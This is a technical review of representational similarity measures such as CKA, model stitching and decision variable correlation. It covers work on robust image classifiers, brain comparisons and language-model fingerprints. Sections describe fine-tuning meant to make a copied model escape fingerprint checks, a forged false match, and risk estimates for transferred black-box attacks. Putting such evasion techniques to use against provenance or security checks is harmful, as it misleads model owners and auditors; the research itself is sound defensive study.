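According to Davari and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues (2021) used CKA to show that vision transformers have more uniform representations across their layers than convolutional networks do. But when Davari and colleagues retrained a convolutional network to have high CKA between all its layers, it stayed almost as accurate as before. An accurate convolutional network can therefore also have early and late layers that are similar by this measure.

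The original observation still stands, because the retrained network did not come from ordinary training, and the two architectures can still differ reliably when researchers train them in the usual way. The explanation becomes less certain, because a few strong patterns from an early block can persist in the residual stream through all the later blocks. The map would then look uniform no matter how much the later blocks contributed along weaker directions. Repeating the removal test with dominant images would show whether the uniformity holds for most inputs.

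*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures by testing how well small image changes designed to fool one network also fooled another. Changing the architecture affected this behavioural similarity more than changing the starting weights or training settings such as the learning rate. This supports the general view that different architectures arrive at different solutions, but the paper did not test whether a transformer's layers are more uniform.

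### Networks trained to resist attacks

Jones and colleagues (2022) proposed that classifiers trained to withstand adversarial changes to images become very similar, whatever their architecture or starting weights. If so, a researcher who understood one such network would largely understand the others. A key part of their evidence was high CKA between networks trained on ImageNet.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* tested this proposal with CKA and three other measures. On the full ImageNet, similarity in the last hidden layer rose with robustness by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only nearest-neighbour overlap correlated significantly with robustness.

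The researchers also compared the networks' predictions, because robust networks that were interchangeable should give the same label to most images. Average agreement fell as robustness rose, and was much lower than the networks' accuracies allowed. Three of the four measures gave slightly higher similarity for images on which two networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed.

To find the source of the disagreement, the researchers replaced the output layer of each robust ImageNet network with a new one trained on the existing representation. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals but agreed with one another more often. The representations therefore contained similar information, and much of the disagreement came from how the original output layers used it.

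In another test, the researchers altered a picture for each network until the network represented it almost exactly like a picture from a different class. This adds only the features that the network itself relies on. When they showed these images to other networks, the similarity of the representations and the agreement of the predictions rose with robustness, including on CIFAR-10. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, even networks with different architectures shared many invariances, meaning that they ignored many of the same changes to an image.

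Similarity scores can be manipulated, but this does little to weaken the claim about representations on ImageNet, since nobody tampered with the networks and four different measures agree. The possibility of manipulation does mean that similar representations are not enough to infer that networks are interchangeable, and the comparison of predictions shows that these networks are not. The narrower claim that robust ImageNet classifiers have similar last hidden layers and rely on similar features still stands. The researchers recommend treating similarity measures as exploratory tools and confirming any result with further experiments.

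### Resemblance to the brain

Claims that a network is brain-like depend on comparing it with a recording that has few inputs, few neurons and a lot of noise, so all the biases described above can affect the score. Cloos and colleagues optimised random numbers to match recordings closely, but the optimised numbers did not capture all the task information in the recordings. A high score alone therefore cannot establish that a network processes images as the brain does.

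Some researchers train networks to match brain data. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Dapello and colleagues (2023) included CKA between the network and monkey brain recordings in their training loss. The resulting networks behaved more like humans and were harder to fool with adversarial images. A high CKA with those recordings shows only that the training worked, but the changes in behaviour are separate evidence that the recordings were useful.

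Many studies fit a linear regression that predicts brain responses from a network's activations, instead of using CKA. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested whether networks that predict equally well are equivalent. They fitted regressions for 14 image networks to four people's fMRI responses in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. All the networks predicted responses to new images with similar accuracy.

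The researchers then searched for tiny changes to each image that would greatly alter the predicted response. Standard networks were very sensitive to such changes, though some more than others, and a change that worked on one network often had little effect on another. Adversarially trained networks were much less sensitive. In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a face moved the predicted response of a face-selective region far outside its expected range, while shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect.

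Two networks can therefore predict the same recordings equally well and still respond differently to nearly identical images. McNeal and Ratan Murty argue that the stable networks are better models of the brain. Their argument assumes that the brain hardly responds to changes people cannot see. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how these particular changes affect the recorded regions.

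These results weaken rankings of different networks by brain-likeness, especially when the scores are close or come from standard CKA on layers and regions of different sizes. They do not cast doubt on a network's ability to predict brain responses to ordinary new images, which researchers can check directly. The broad match between early layers and early visual areas is also still supported, because it appears with debiased CKA and disappears when researchers shuffle the images.

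## Similarity scores as evidence of a model's origin

The parties to a dispute over who made a language model can have a reason to tamper with a network, unlike anyone in the previous section. Companies release models under licences that limit what others may do with them, and some developers have presented a modified copy of another company's model as their own work. If a similarity score decides the dispute, a copier gains by lowering it, and an owner who makes a false accusation gains by raising it.

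A fingerprint is a property that could settle a dispute about a model's origin. It has to survive ordinary changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or pruning (deleting parts of the network to make it smaller), and differ between models that separate teams trained from scratch. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a fingerprint based on CKA.

### How REEF compares two models

An investigator using REEF needs access to the activations of both models. The investigator runs each model on 200 inputs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. REEF's score is the linear CKA between the two models' activations at one layer, usually the 18th. Like any CKA score, it can compare models with different widths and neuron orders.

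Most of the tests used Llama-2-7B as the original model. Averaged over all pairs of layers, its CKA was 0.96 with models that other developers had made from it and 0.24 with unrelated models such as Mistral-7B. At layer 18 the figures were 0.997 and 0.222. Even Llemma-7B scored 0.996, despite two rounds of further training. Llama-2-7B had been trained on 2 trillion tokens. Code Llama's developers trained it on about 500 billion more to make a model for programming, and Llemma's developers then trained Code Llama on about another 200 billion.

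Zhang, Liu and colleagues also state a theorem that REEF is invariant to "column-wise" scaling. But their proof covers only uniform scaling, and in their experiment they multiplied everything by 0.8. Scaling neurons separately can change CKA, as it did in the rescaled toy network.

### Fine-tuning meant to lower the score

To test whether someone who copied a model could escape detection, Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with a loss that penalised similarity to the original. The similarity did not fall when they combined this penalty with an ordinary text-generation task. When they used the penalty alone, the model lost the ability to write and answered any input with repetitions such as "and and and". They concluded that such fine-tuning inevitably destroys a model's language ability.

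The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The penalty applied to the CKA between the two models' logits (the scores they give each possible next token), not to the hidden layer that REEF compares. Logits determine what a model writes, so a model can hardly make them very different and still write the same text. A hidden layer can change more freely because the rest of the network may ignore some of its directions. The paper also gives no CKA values for either attempt and no benchmark results for the damaged model.

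The jailbreak defence by Wertheizer and colleagues is a counterexample to "inevitably". Their best version of Mistral-7B had low CKA with the original on harmful prompts and still answered well. But its CKA on harmless prompts stayed high, so a REEF test on ordinary questions might still have identified it as a copy.

### High scores between unrelated models

A fingerprint also fails if unrelated models score too high. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) computed REEF's score between Llama-2-7B and seven unrelated models on five sets of inputs.

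| Probe inputs | CKA of unrelated models with Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.19–0.24 |
| ConfAIde (privacy) | 0.23–0.27 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.43–0.52 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.47–0.64 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.59–0.68 |

Later papers treat two models as related if their similarity score is at least 0.5. By that rule, all seven unrelated models would count as related on the film reviews. A separate threshold for each dataset might solve this, since Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that derived models scored well above unrelated ones on every dataset they tried. The gap was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA and 0.5 on ToxiGen.

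Related and unrelated models are harder to tell apart when the models are newer. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested REEF on seven model families, including Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, using 200 TruthfulQA inputs and layer 18. The 98 related pairs had an average CKA of 0.89, while the 672 unrelated pairs averaged 0.73 and all scored above 0.5.

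The small number of inputs accounts for some of this. For two random matrices with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, Tang and colleagues obtained a CKA of 0.976, which matches the approximation in the previous section. Debiased CKA gave 0.001. But when they applied debiased CKA to 14 of the language models, the average for unrelated pairs fell only from 0.72 to 0.65. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B. They count Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B as unrelated, although the two models are from different generations of the same product line.

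The shared transformer design does not fully explain the high scores either. Tang and colleagues replaced the weights of one model from each family with random ones, and the average debiased CKA fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training on similar text for similar purposes probably makes models more alike, even when different developers train them.

None of these papers explains why unrelated models score about 0.2 with Llama-2-7B but about 0.7 with one another, even on the same dataset and at the same layer. A few inputs with very large activations could be responsible, as in the image classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues studied. If such inputs dominate Llama-2-7B's activations at that layer, its CKA with models without this pattern would be low. Its CKA with its own descendants would stay near 1 as long as the pattern remained, even if everything else changed. This would fit Llemma's score of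 0.996 after 700 billion tokens of further training, and the score of only 0.674 between the two versions of Qwen3-1.7B. Recomputing the scores without the inputs with the largest activations would test this.

### The trajectory fingerprint

Tang and colleagues propose a different fingerprint, which records how much each layer changes a model's activations. Let $h_i^{(l)}$ be the activation vector of the last token of input $i$ after layer $l$. For each input and layer, they compute three numbers:

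$$\rho_i^{(l)}=\frac{\|h_i^{(l+1)}-h_i^{(l)}\|}{\|h_i^{(l)}\|},\qquad \delta_i^{(l)}=\rho_i^{(l)}-\rho_i^{(l-1)},\qquad e_i^{(l)}=\|h_i^{(l+1)}-h_i^{(0)}\|$$

The first is the relative size of the layer's change, the second is how much that size differs from the previous layer's, and the third is the total distance from the starting vector. At the first layer, $\delta$ is set to 0. Each number has its average over all inputs at that layer subtracted, then is divided by its typical spread in the model. The fingerprint similarity is the cosine between the two models' triples for the same input at the same relative depth, averaged over all inputs and depths.

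Suppose one layer changes the vector for a particular question twice as much as for an average question. The score rises if the layer at the same depth in the other model also changes that question's vector more than average. The score can range from −1 to 1. Reordering the neurons does not affect the score because it depends only on the lengths of these changes.

With 200 ToxiGen inputs and a threshold of 0.5, this method correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs. The average similarity score was 0.89 for related pairs and 0.25 for unrelated pairs.

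Tang and colleagues then simulated a copier who knows exactly how the method works but not which inputs the owner will use. They fine-tuned Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to keep predicting text well while reducing their similarity to the original models on 200 TruthfulQA inputs. On those inputs, the similarity quickly fell towards −1. On the owner's private inputs, 200 examples from ToxiGen, it stayed above 0.5 throughout the 1,000 training steps. Putting more weight on evasion lowered the similarity on the private inputs only slightly more and increasingly damaged the models' abilities.

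A score near −1 means that inputs that used to cause unusually large changes now cause unusually small ones, and vice versa. Unrelated models average 0.25, so a score this low would look suspicious to anyone who happened to test the same inputs.

### Changes in attention

In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also use CKA, but they apply it to changes in a model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They run the model on pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each attention head (one of several attention units in a layer), they subtract one prompt's table of attention weights from the other's and keep the three largest singular values of the difference. The values for each prompt pair form one row of a matrix, and CKA compares the matrices of two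 models.

The evasion test used a related pair of Gemma-2 models. The simulated copier knew between 12 and 48 of the owner's 60 prompt pairs and had a fixed limit of 96 training steps. The table gives CKA with the original on the known pairs, the rest of the 60, and 60 new pairs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Known pairs | CKA, known pairs | CKA, rest of the 60 | CKA, new pairs | Perplexity |
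|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.738 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 21.95 |
| 24 | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.990 | 22.32 |
| 36 | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.988 | 23.05 |
| 48 | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 23.75 |

Before this training, the model had a CKA of 0.992 on the known pairs and a perplexity of 27.69. The training didn't ruin the model, since perplexity improved in every run, though less than with ordinary fine-tuning, which brought it below 20. The fingerprint hardly changed. The lowest CKA, 0.738, is still well above 0.5 and comes from only 12 prompt pairs.

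Zhang, Xu and colleagues state that the test covers one pair of models and a fixed budget, and that the training did not directly minimise CKA. The training objective was to shrink the attention differences, which is a poor way to lower CKA because CKA ignores uniform scaling. Halving every difference would have left the score unchanged.

### Comparing weights

SELF avoids probe inputs altogether by comparing the models' attention weights. An attention head multiplies its input $H$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, and the attention weights depend on the product $HW_QW_K^\top H^\top$. Two matrices derived from the weights supply the fingerprint:

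$$X_\sigma=W_QW_K^\top,\qquad X_\lambda=W_Q^\top W_K$$

For any invertible matrix $C$, replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QC$ and $W_K$ with $W_KC^{-\top}$ does not change the attention weights or $X_\sigma$. It turns $X_\lambda$ into $C^\top X_\lambda C^{-\top}$, which has the same eigenvalues. Reordering the hidden dimensions does not change the singular values of $X_\sigma$ or the eigenvalues of $X_\lambda$. Zhang, Xu and Zheng take the 256 largest of each from the first eight layers, normalise them, and add up the absolute differences between two models. They treat a total below 24 as evidence of a common origin.

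SELF judges two models to be related if the distance between them is below 24. Llama-2-7B is at a distance of 0.8 from its chat version, 12.7 from Code Llama, 23.3 from a heavily pruned model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 34.5 from the nearest unrelated model. On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven families, SELF was 99.6% accurate, compared with 89.4% for REEF. Zhang, Xu and Zheng chose the threshold because it gave the highest accuracy on LeafBench, so the 99.6% is slightly inflated, but any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99%.

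They also tried to defeat SELF by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, first to move its fingerprint away from the original and then to imitate that of Qwen2.5-7B. In the first case, the distance from the original stayed below 17, although the model became much worse at predicting text. In the second, the model ended at a distance of about 6 from the original and 53 from Qwen2.5-7B, while its perplexity on one benchmark passed 4,000 (they regard anything above 60 as unacceptable). All this happened within about 15 training steps. A model that degrades so quickly was probably trained with steps that were far too large, so the result is weak evidence about how a more careful attempt would turn out.

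The invariance dilemma also applies to SELF, because SELF depends on the weights, and different weights can compute the same function. SELF is invariant to only some of the symmetries that a model may have.

### Why the evasion attempts failed

These methods might have resisted evasion because the measures are hard to change, because the owner's inputs were private, or because the attempts were weak. The trajectory experiment is the most informative because it used the same models, measure and training for the known and private inputs. The score on the known inputs fell almost to its minimum, so the measure itself was not hard to change. The score on the private inputs stayed above 0.5 because the training had never used them.

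It is uncertain how much protection keeping inputs private gives in general. The trajectory experiment used 200 known inputs from one dataset and 200 private ones from another, and Tang and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work. The jailbreak defence also changed CKA mainly on the kind of prompt used in training. But when Davari and colleagues trained image classifiers to produce altered CKA maps, the alterations persisted on Patch Camelyon, so a change can carry over to very different inputs. However, they altered the similarities between layers of one network, which is different from hiding a network's resemblance to its original.

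Weak attempts to change the scores explain at least part of the other results. The training in the REEF test penalised similar outputs, and the training in the AttnDiff test shrank a quantity whose overall size does not affect CKA. SELF has no inputs to keep secret, so its resistance must come from the measure or from the weakness of the attempts, and the experiments cannot show which.

In all four cases, the method's inventors also designed the attack on it. This is limited evidence even if they acted in good faith, because a failed attack shows only that one particular attempt did not work. Someone who gains from evasion will keep adjusting the attack until it succeeds, while a method's inventors have little reason to continue after a failure. Only one optimised attack in the four papers targeted another group's method, and it succeeded. Zhang, Xu and Zheng searched for inputs that would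 make HuRef, an older fingerprint that combines weights with chosen tokens, produce a false match. They raised the similarity between Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95% without changing either model.

Results can vary between research groups even when nobody is trying to evade anything. With the same threshold of 0.5, REEF wrongly accused none of 33 unrelated models in the tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues and all 672 unrelated pairs in those by Tang and colleagues. AttnDiff gave unrelated models less than 0.22 in its own paper, but an average of 0.75 when Tang and colleagues tested it. The choice of models probably accounts for much of this, but some results differ for the same pair of models:

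| Comparison with Llama-2-7B | Result in the REEF paper | Result from Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| REEF score of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a pruned copy | 0.968 | 0.573 |
| REEF score of its instruction-tuned version | 0.971 | 0.424 |
| Cosine similarity of all weights with WizardMath-7B, a fine-tuned copy | 0.025 | 0.9996 |

In the third row, a rival method looks useless in one paper and nearly perfect in the other. The 2024 version of the REEF paper also reports the same three scores, to four decimal places, for three pruned models and for three unrelated comparisons with a merged model. At least one set is probably a copying error.

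Private inputs make evasion harder, but they also let an owner choose inputs on which an unrelated model looks like a copy. For example, Mistral-7B's REEF score with Llama-2-7B is 0.20 on TruthfulQA but 0.68 on the film reviews. To protect both the owner and the accused, someone other than the owner would have to choose the inputs, keep them secret until the test, and report how unrelated models score on them.

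With that safeguard, a high score can still be good evidence. If a suspect model scores 0.99 on inputs where a wide range of unrelated models score about 0.2, a common origin is the most plausible explanation. A low score is weaker evidence of independence, because someone who copied a model has a motive to lower the score, and nobody has established how hard that is.

### CKA in estimates of attack risk

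Being able to change the score would also matter in security testing. An attacker who cannot examine a classifier can develop an attack on a substitute and then use it on the real target. No company can test its classifier against every possible substitute, so Cox and Bunzel propose choosing a few by their CKA with the target in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025). They assume that a similar substitute shares more of the target's weaknesses, and that including dissimilar ones covers a wider range of attacks.

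The paper recommends testing more than two substitutes, including at least one from a similar group (a CKA of about 0.55 or more with the target) and one from a dissimilar group (about 0.35 or less). It bases these thresholds on earlier work by Klause and Bunzel, which found that most convolutional classifiers score between 0.32 and 0.57. A regression would then estimate the overall risk from the results. The paper reports no experiments, and its claim that CKA predicts how well attacks transfer is also based on that earlier work.

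The two thresholds are only 0.2 apart, and training can change CKA by much more than that. The penalty that Smerkous and colleagues used roughly halved the average CKA between CIFAR-10 classifiers, with almost no loss in the ensemble's accuracy. Even without such a penalty, two large networks that differ only in their random starting weights may have a low CKA because different images dominate each of them. A tester would then put a substitute in the dissimilar group even though it has the same architecture as the target.

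The link between CKA and transfer is also unreliable in language models, since Wertheizer and colleagues found that it reversed when they compared models from different families.

The effect of a misleading CKA score depends on how the tester uses it. If CKA only helps to choose the substitutes, the selection becomes less varied, but the tester still runs real attacks and counts how many succeed. If the regression uses CKA to predict whether untried attacks would succeed, an error in CKA becomes an error in the risk estimate. Cox and Bunzel expect companies to use such estimates to show compliance with regulations such as the EU AI Act. A company could then report a lower risk by reducing its classifier's CKA similarity to common substitutes, even if the same attacks still worked.

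## Checking a similarity claim against behaviour

Researchers can't tell from a similarity score alone whether it is misleading. To check, they can compare the score with what chance would produce, join the two networks and test whether the result works, or compare only the activations that a task needs. Each check detects some of the problems in the previous sections and misses others.

### Shuffling the inputs

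In a similarity calculation, row 1 of $X$ and row 1 of $Y$ belong to the same photograph. If a researcher shuffles the rows of $Y$, a cat in one network may be paired with a truck in the other. Any similarity that remains cannot come from the two networks responding alike to the same inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses this to calibrate scores:

1. Compute the ordinary score, $s_{\text{obs}}$.
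2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including $s_{\text{obs}}$, and find the value $\tau$ that only the top 5% exceed. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and $\tau$ is the 191st smallest.
4. Rescale the ordinary score so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

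A CKA of 0.80 becomes 0.79 if $\tau$ is 0.05, but only 0.17 if $\tau$ is 0.76. The method works with any measure that has a known maximum. It needs little computation for CKA because shuffling only reorders a table the researcher has already computed. On one consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

Calibration removes the bias that affects wide layers and small sets of inputs, and it can also correct for a search over layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the highest score that arises by chance grows with depth. To correct for this, the researcher has to apply the same shuffle to all the layers of one model, find the highest score across all pairs, and repeat with new shuffles. Calibrating each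 pair separately does not account for the search. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the shared-shuffle procedure for all its measures.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations of different neural networks become more alike as the networks grow more capable, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Part of their evidence was that better language models had representations more similar to those of image models.

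*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the comparison with 1,024 pictures and matching texts. It covers 204 pairs of one language model and one image model, and takes the highest similarity over all layers. The table shows how strongly that similarity correlated with the language model's ability. (The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.)

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
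|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The paper concludes that the trend in CKA disappears. This describes debiased CKA better than linear CKA, which still has a correlation of 0.45. Debiased CKA probably lost its whole trend because debiasing corrects each score for width but not for choosing the highest score.

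Nearest-neighbour overlap hardly changed because its chance level is low. The version used here divides the number of shared neighbours by $k$, so two unrelated representations of $n$ inputs have an expected overlap of $k/(n-1)$, whatever their width. With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$, that is about 0.01.

The growth in similarity weakened, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, both by global measures such as CKA and by neighbour overlap. The paper therefore proposes a narrower claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that capable models converge on which inputs are neighbours. Comparisons between video models and language models showed a similar pattern.

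The paper also claims that the distances to those neighbours differ between the models. Its evidence is that RBF CKA with a very narrow kernel was near 1 before calibration and near 0 afterwards. This evidence is weak because, as in the experiment with the two cubes, a very narrow kernel may produce a table of similarities that shows little except that each input resembles itself. Shuffling cannot change such a table much, so the calibrated score would be near 0 even if the models had similar local distances.

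Shi and colleagues explain the dispute by arranging similarity criteria in a lattice, a structure that shows which are stronger than others. Two representations with the same full geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true. The Platonic hypothesis is at the top of the lattice and neighbour overlap is near the bottom, so the overlap results are compatible with the hypothesis but cannot establish it.

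Calibration only rules out similarity that arises by chance. In an earlier example, two unrelated networks shared one extreme outlier among 10,000 inputs, and their CKA was 0.9. Shuffling almost always pairs that outlier with an ordinary input, so the shuffled scores would be close to 0 and the calibrated score would stay near 0.9. High scores caused by dominant images in ordinary networks would remain high after calibration for the same reason.

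The paper reports a calibrated CKA of 0 between unrelated random networks that received the same Gaussian noise as input. With photographs, however, early layers could get a high calibrated score even if neither network had learned anything, because shuffling would destroy the agreement that these layers inherit from the pixels.

A permutation test also requires the inputs to be interchangeable. If 1,000 inputs are frames from 50 videos, shuffling individual frames separates frames from the same video and invalidates the test. The researcher should use shuffles that keep each video's frames together, such as swapping whole videos.

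### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The researcher cuts trained networks $A$ and $B$ at some layer $\ell$ and connects the first part of $A$ to the last part of $B$ through a small new layer $T$, called the stitch:

$$h(x)=B_{>\ell}\bigl(T(A_{\le\ell}(x))\bigr)$$

In convolutional networks, the stitch usually only mixes the channels at each position of the image. The weights of $A$ and $B$ stay fixed while the stitch is trained, normally on the true labels. If the combined network is at least as accurate as $B$ alone, researchers usually conclude that the two networks are compatible at that layer.

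Stitching can expose similarity scores that are misleadingly low or high. If someone moves a class's activations along a direction that doesn't affect the next layer, CKA with the original activations may fall sharply, but a stitch that passes the new activations on unchanged gives exactly the original outputs. The toy networks' score was misleadingly high, since their CKA rose from 0 to 0.997 only because both had an extra neuron for the daytime cat. Network A's activations are identical for the two trucks, so no stitch can let network B distinguish the daytime truck from the night-time one. The combined network labels at most three of the four photographs correctly.

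However, a stitch can succeed when two networks use entirely different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one classifier on handwritten digits with random background colours, so only the shape of the digit predicted the label. They trained another on plain coloured squares. Then they stitched the colour network into the digit network, using pictures in which each digit always had the same background colour. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

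The colour network might have passed on some information about shape, so a further test removed the digits altogether. A network trained on grey digits was 99.0% accurate. With activations from the colour network and a stitch trained on plain coloured squares, accuracy was 100% at every layer tested.

They also stitched a network trained on ImageNet photographs into one that recognises birdsong from spectrograms, pairing ten kinds of photograph with ten kinds of bird. In another test they replaced the first network with random vectors with added noise, arranged in one cluster per class. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for stitches before each of five blocks and before the final classification layer.

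| Stitch | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Receiving network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs into birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

Smith and colleagues attribute these results mainly to clustering. If a network gathers each class into a tight cluster and the cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{10}$ are linearly independent, then for any targets $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_{10}$ there is a matrix $T$ with

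$$T\mu_i=\nu_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

The stitch can therefore map each cluster to a region that the second network assigns to the desired class, whatever the cluster originally represented. When the researchers spread the noise clusters out so that they overlapped, accuracy fell.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a suitable map. Stitching layers at different depths can give misleading results too. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, found that small residual networks could reach high accuracy when a late layer of one fed a much earlier layer of another. Taken at face value, this would mean that layers at very different depths do the same job.

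*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the stitch itself learns. This control would probably not have exposed the birdsong result, because an untrained network is unlikely to produce tight clusters.

Another option is to train the stitch to reproduce the second network's activations instead of the labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends this as a compromise between comparing representations and comparing outputs. A stitch from photographs to birdsong could not easily pass this test, because nothing links a picture of a fish to one particular recording. But the test can fail to distinguish networks that classify the same pictures using different clues.

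### Testing what each network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, changed the images that the stitch learns from:

1. Take a training image $x$ and start a second image $x'$ as random noise.
2. Adjust the pixels of $x'$ in 200 small steps until network $A$'s activations at the stitch are almost the same as for $x$.
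3. Do this for every training image, and train the stitch so that the combined network responds to $x'$ as network $B$ does.
4. Test the combined network on ordinary images and measure how closely its label probabilities match $B$'s.

Suppose that $A$ recognises colours and $B$ recognises digits. For a picture of a 7 on a red background, $x'$ may be a red picture with meaningless specks in place of the digit. $A$ responds to both pictures in the same way, but $B$ does not detect a 7 in $x'$. The stitch therefore learns to map $A$'s activations for red to $B$'s response to the specks, and the combined network performs badly on real digits. The method must use $B$'s own responses as the target, because a stitch trained on the true labels can still learn to map red to 7.

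Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that relied on a planted coloured pixel that revealed the class, and did little better than chance on pictures without it. Ordinary stitching into a normal CIFAR-10 network still gave high agreement in the deep layers, whether the stitch learned from labels, outputs or activations. With the new images, agreement quickly fell to chance. Two normal networks with different starting weights agreed much better.

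Ordinary stitching supported an earlier finding that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks are functionally similar to ordinary networks, but the new version revealed differences between them. Pairs of attack-resistant networks agreed most closely, which fits the evidence from similarity measures in the section on published conclusions.

Computing CKA on the same altered images also revealed differences that ordinary CKA missed, but the resulting scores could still differ considerably from the stitching results. Nobody has an independent measure of how similar the networks are, so this disagreement does not prove that stitching was right.

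The method also needs a new set of images for every first network and layer, and the researchers tested it only on image classifiers. In one control, they stitched a large vision transformer to itself, so leaving the activations unchanged would have been a perfect solution. The version that learned from outputs failed to find this solution, so its low scores could reflect poor training.

### Decision variable correlation

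A similarity measure can also leave out activity that is not needed for a chosen task. For two classes, such as cats and dogs, a linear classifier gives each picture one number, called the decision variable. A large positive number might mean a clear cat, a large negative number a clear dog, and a number near 0 a doubtful case. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) compared these numbers between networks and monkey brains.

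They first reduced each representation to its 25 largest principal components. For every pair of classes, they used linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates the two, and measured each picture's position along it. They then correlated the positions in the two representations, separately for the pictures of each class, and averaged the results. Because each correlation uses pictures from only one class, two networks do not score highly just for separating cats from dogs, for example. To score highly, they must also place the same cat pictures closer to the dogs.

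Noise in the recordings lowers such correlations, so the method corrects for it. Each set of neurons is split into halves, and the correlation between representations, $r_{\text{cross}}$, is divided by the correlation between halves of the same representation, $r_{\text{self}}$:

$$\rho=\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

Both are geometric means over the possible pairs of halves. If $r_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.3 and $r_{\text{self}}$ is 0.6, the corrected value is 0.5.

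The brain data came from two macaques that saw 3,200 pictures in eight categories. With 100 neurons per animal from two visual areas, V4 and IT, the correlation between the monkeys was about 0.57. For 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29. More accurate networks resembled the monkeys less, with a correlation of −0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and similarity. Neither adversarial training nor larger training sets made the networks as similar to the monkeys as the monkeys were to each other, although adversarial training made the networks much more similar to one another.

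This counts against McNeal and Ratan Murty's view that attack-resistant networks are better models of the brain. However, they studied responses to tiny changes in an image, while Qian and colleagues studied which ordinary pictures are hard to classify. A network could resemble the brain in one respect but not the other. Two monkeys are also a small sample for estimating how much brains differ from each other.

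A single extreme input should have little effect on decision variable correlation, because linear discriminant analysis gives little weight to a direction in which pictures of the same class vary a lot. Moving a whole class can have a larger effect. The analysis finds the direction that best separates the classes, which need not be the one the network uses. If someone moves the representations of all the cat pictures far along a direction that the output weights ignore, that direction will separate cats from dogs very well, so the analysis will give it more weight. The score can then change even though every output stays the same. This follows from how the analysis works and is not a published result. Reducing the data to 25 components can also remove a weak pattern that the network uses.

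### Benchmarks with known answers

Another way to evaluate a measure is to apply it to networks whose similarities are known, at least roughly. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of six such tests for 24 measures, covering 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs.

| What differs between the representations | What a good measure should find |
|---|---|
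| Training run | Less similarity when accuracies differ more |
| Training run | Less similarity when individual predictions differ more |
| Share of random labels in training | More similarity between networks with the same share |
| Reliability of a planted clue in training | More similarity between networks with the same reliability |
| Amount of artificial variation in the training data | More similarity between networks with the same amount |
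| Depth within one network | More similarity between layers that are closer together |

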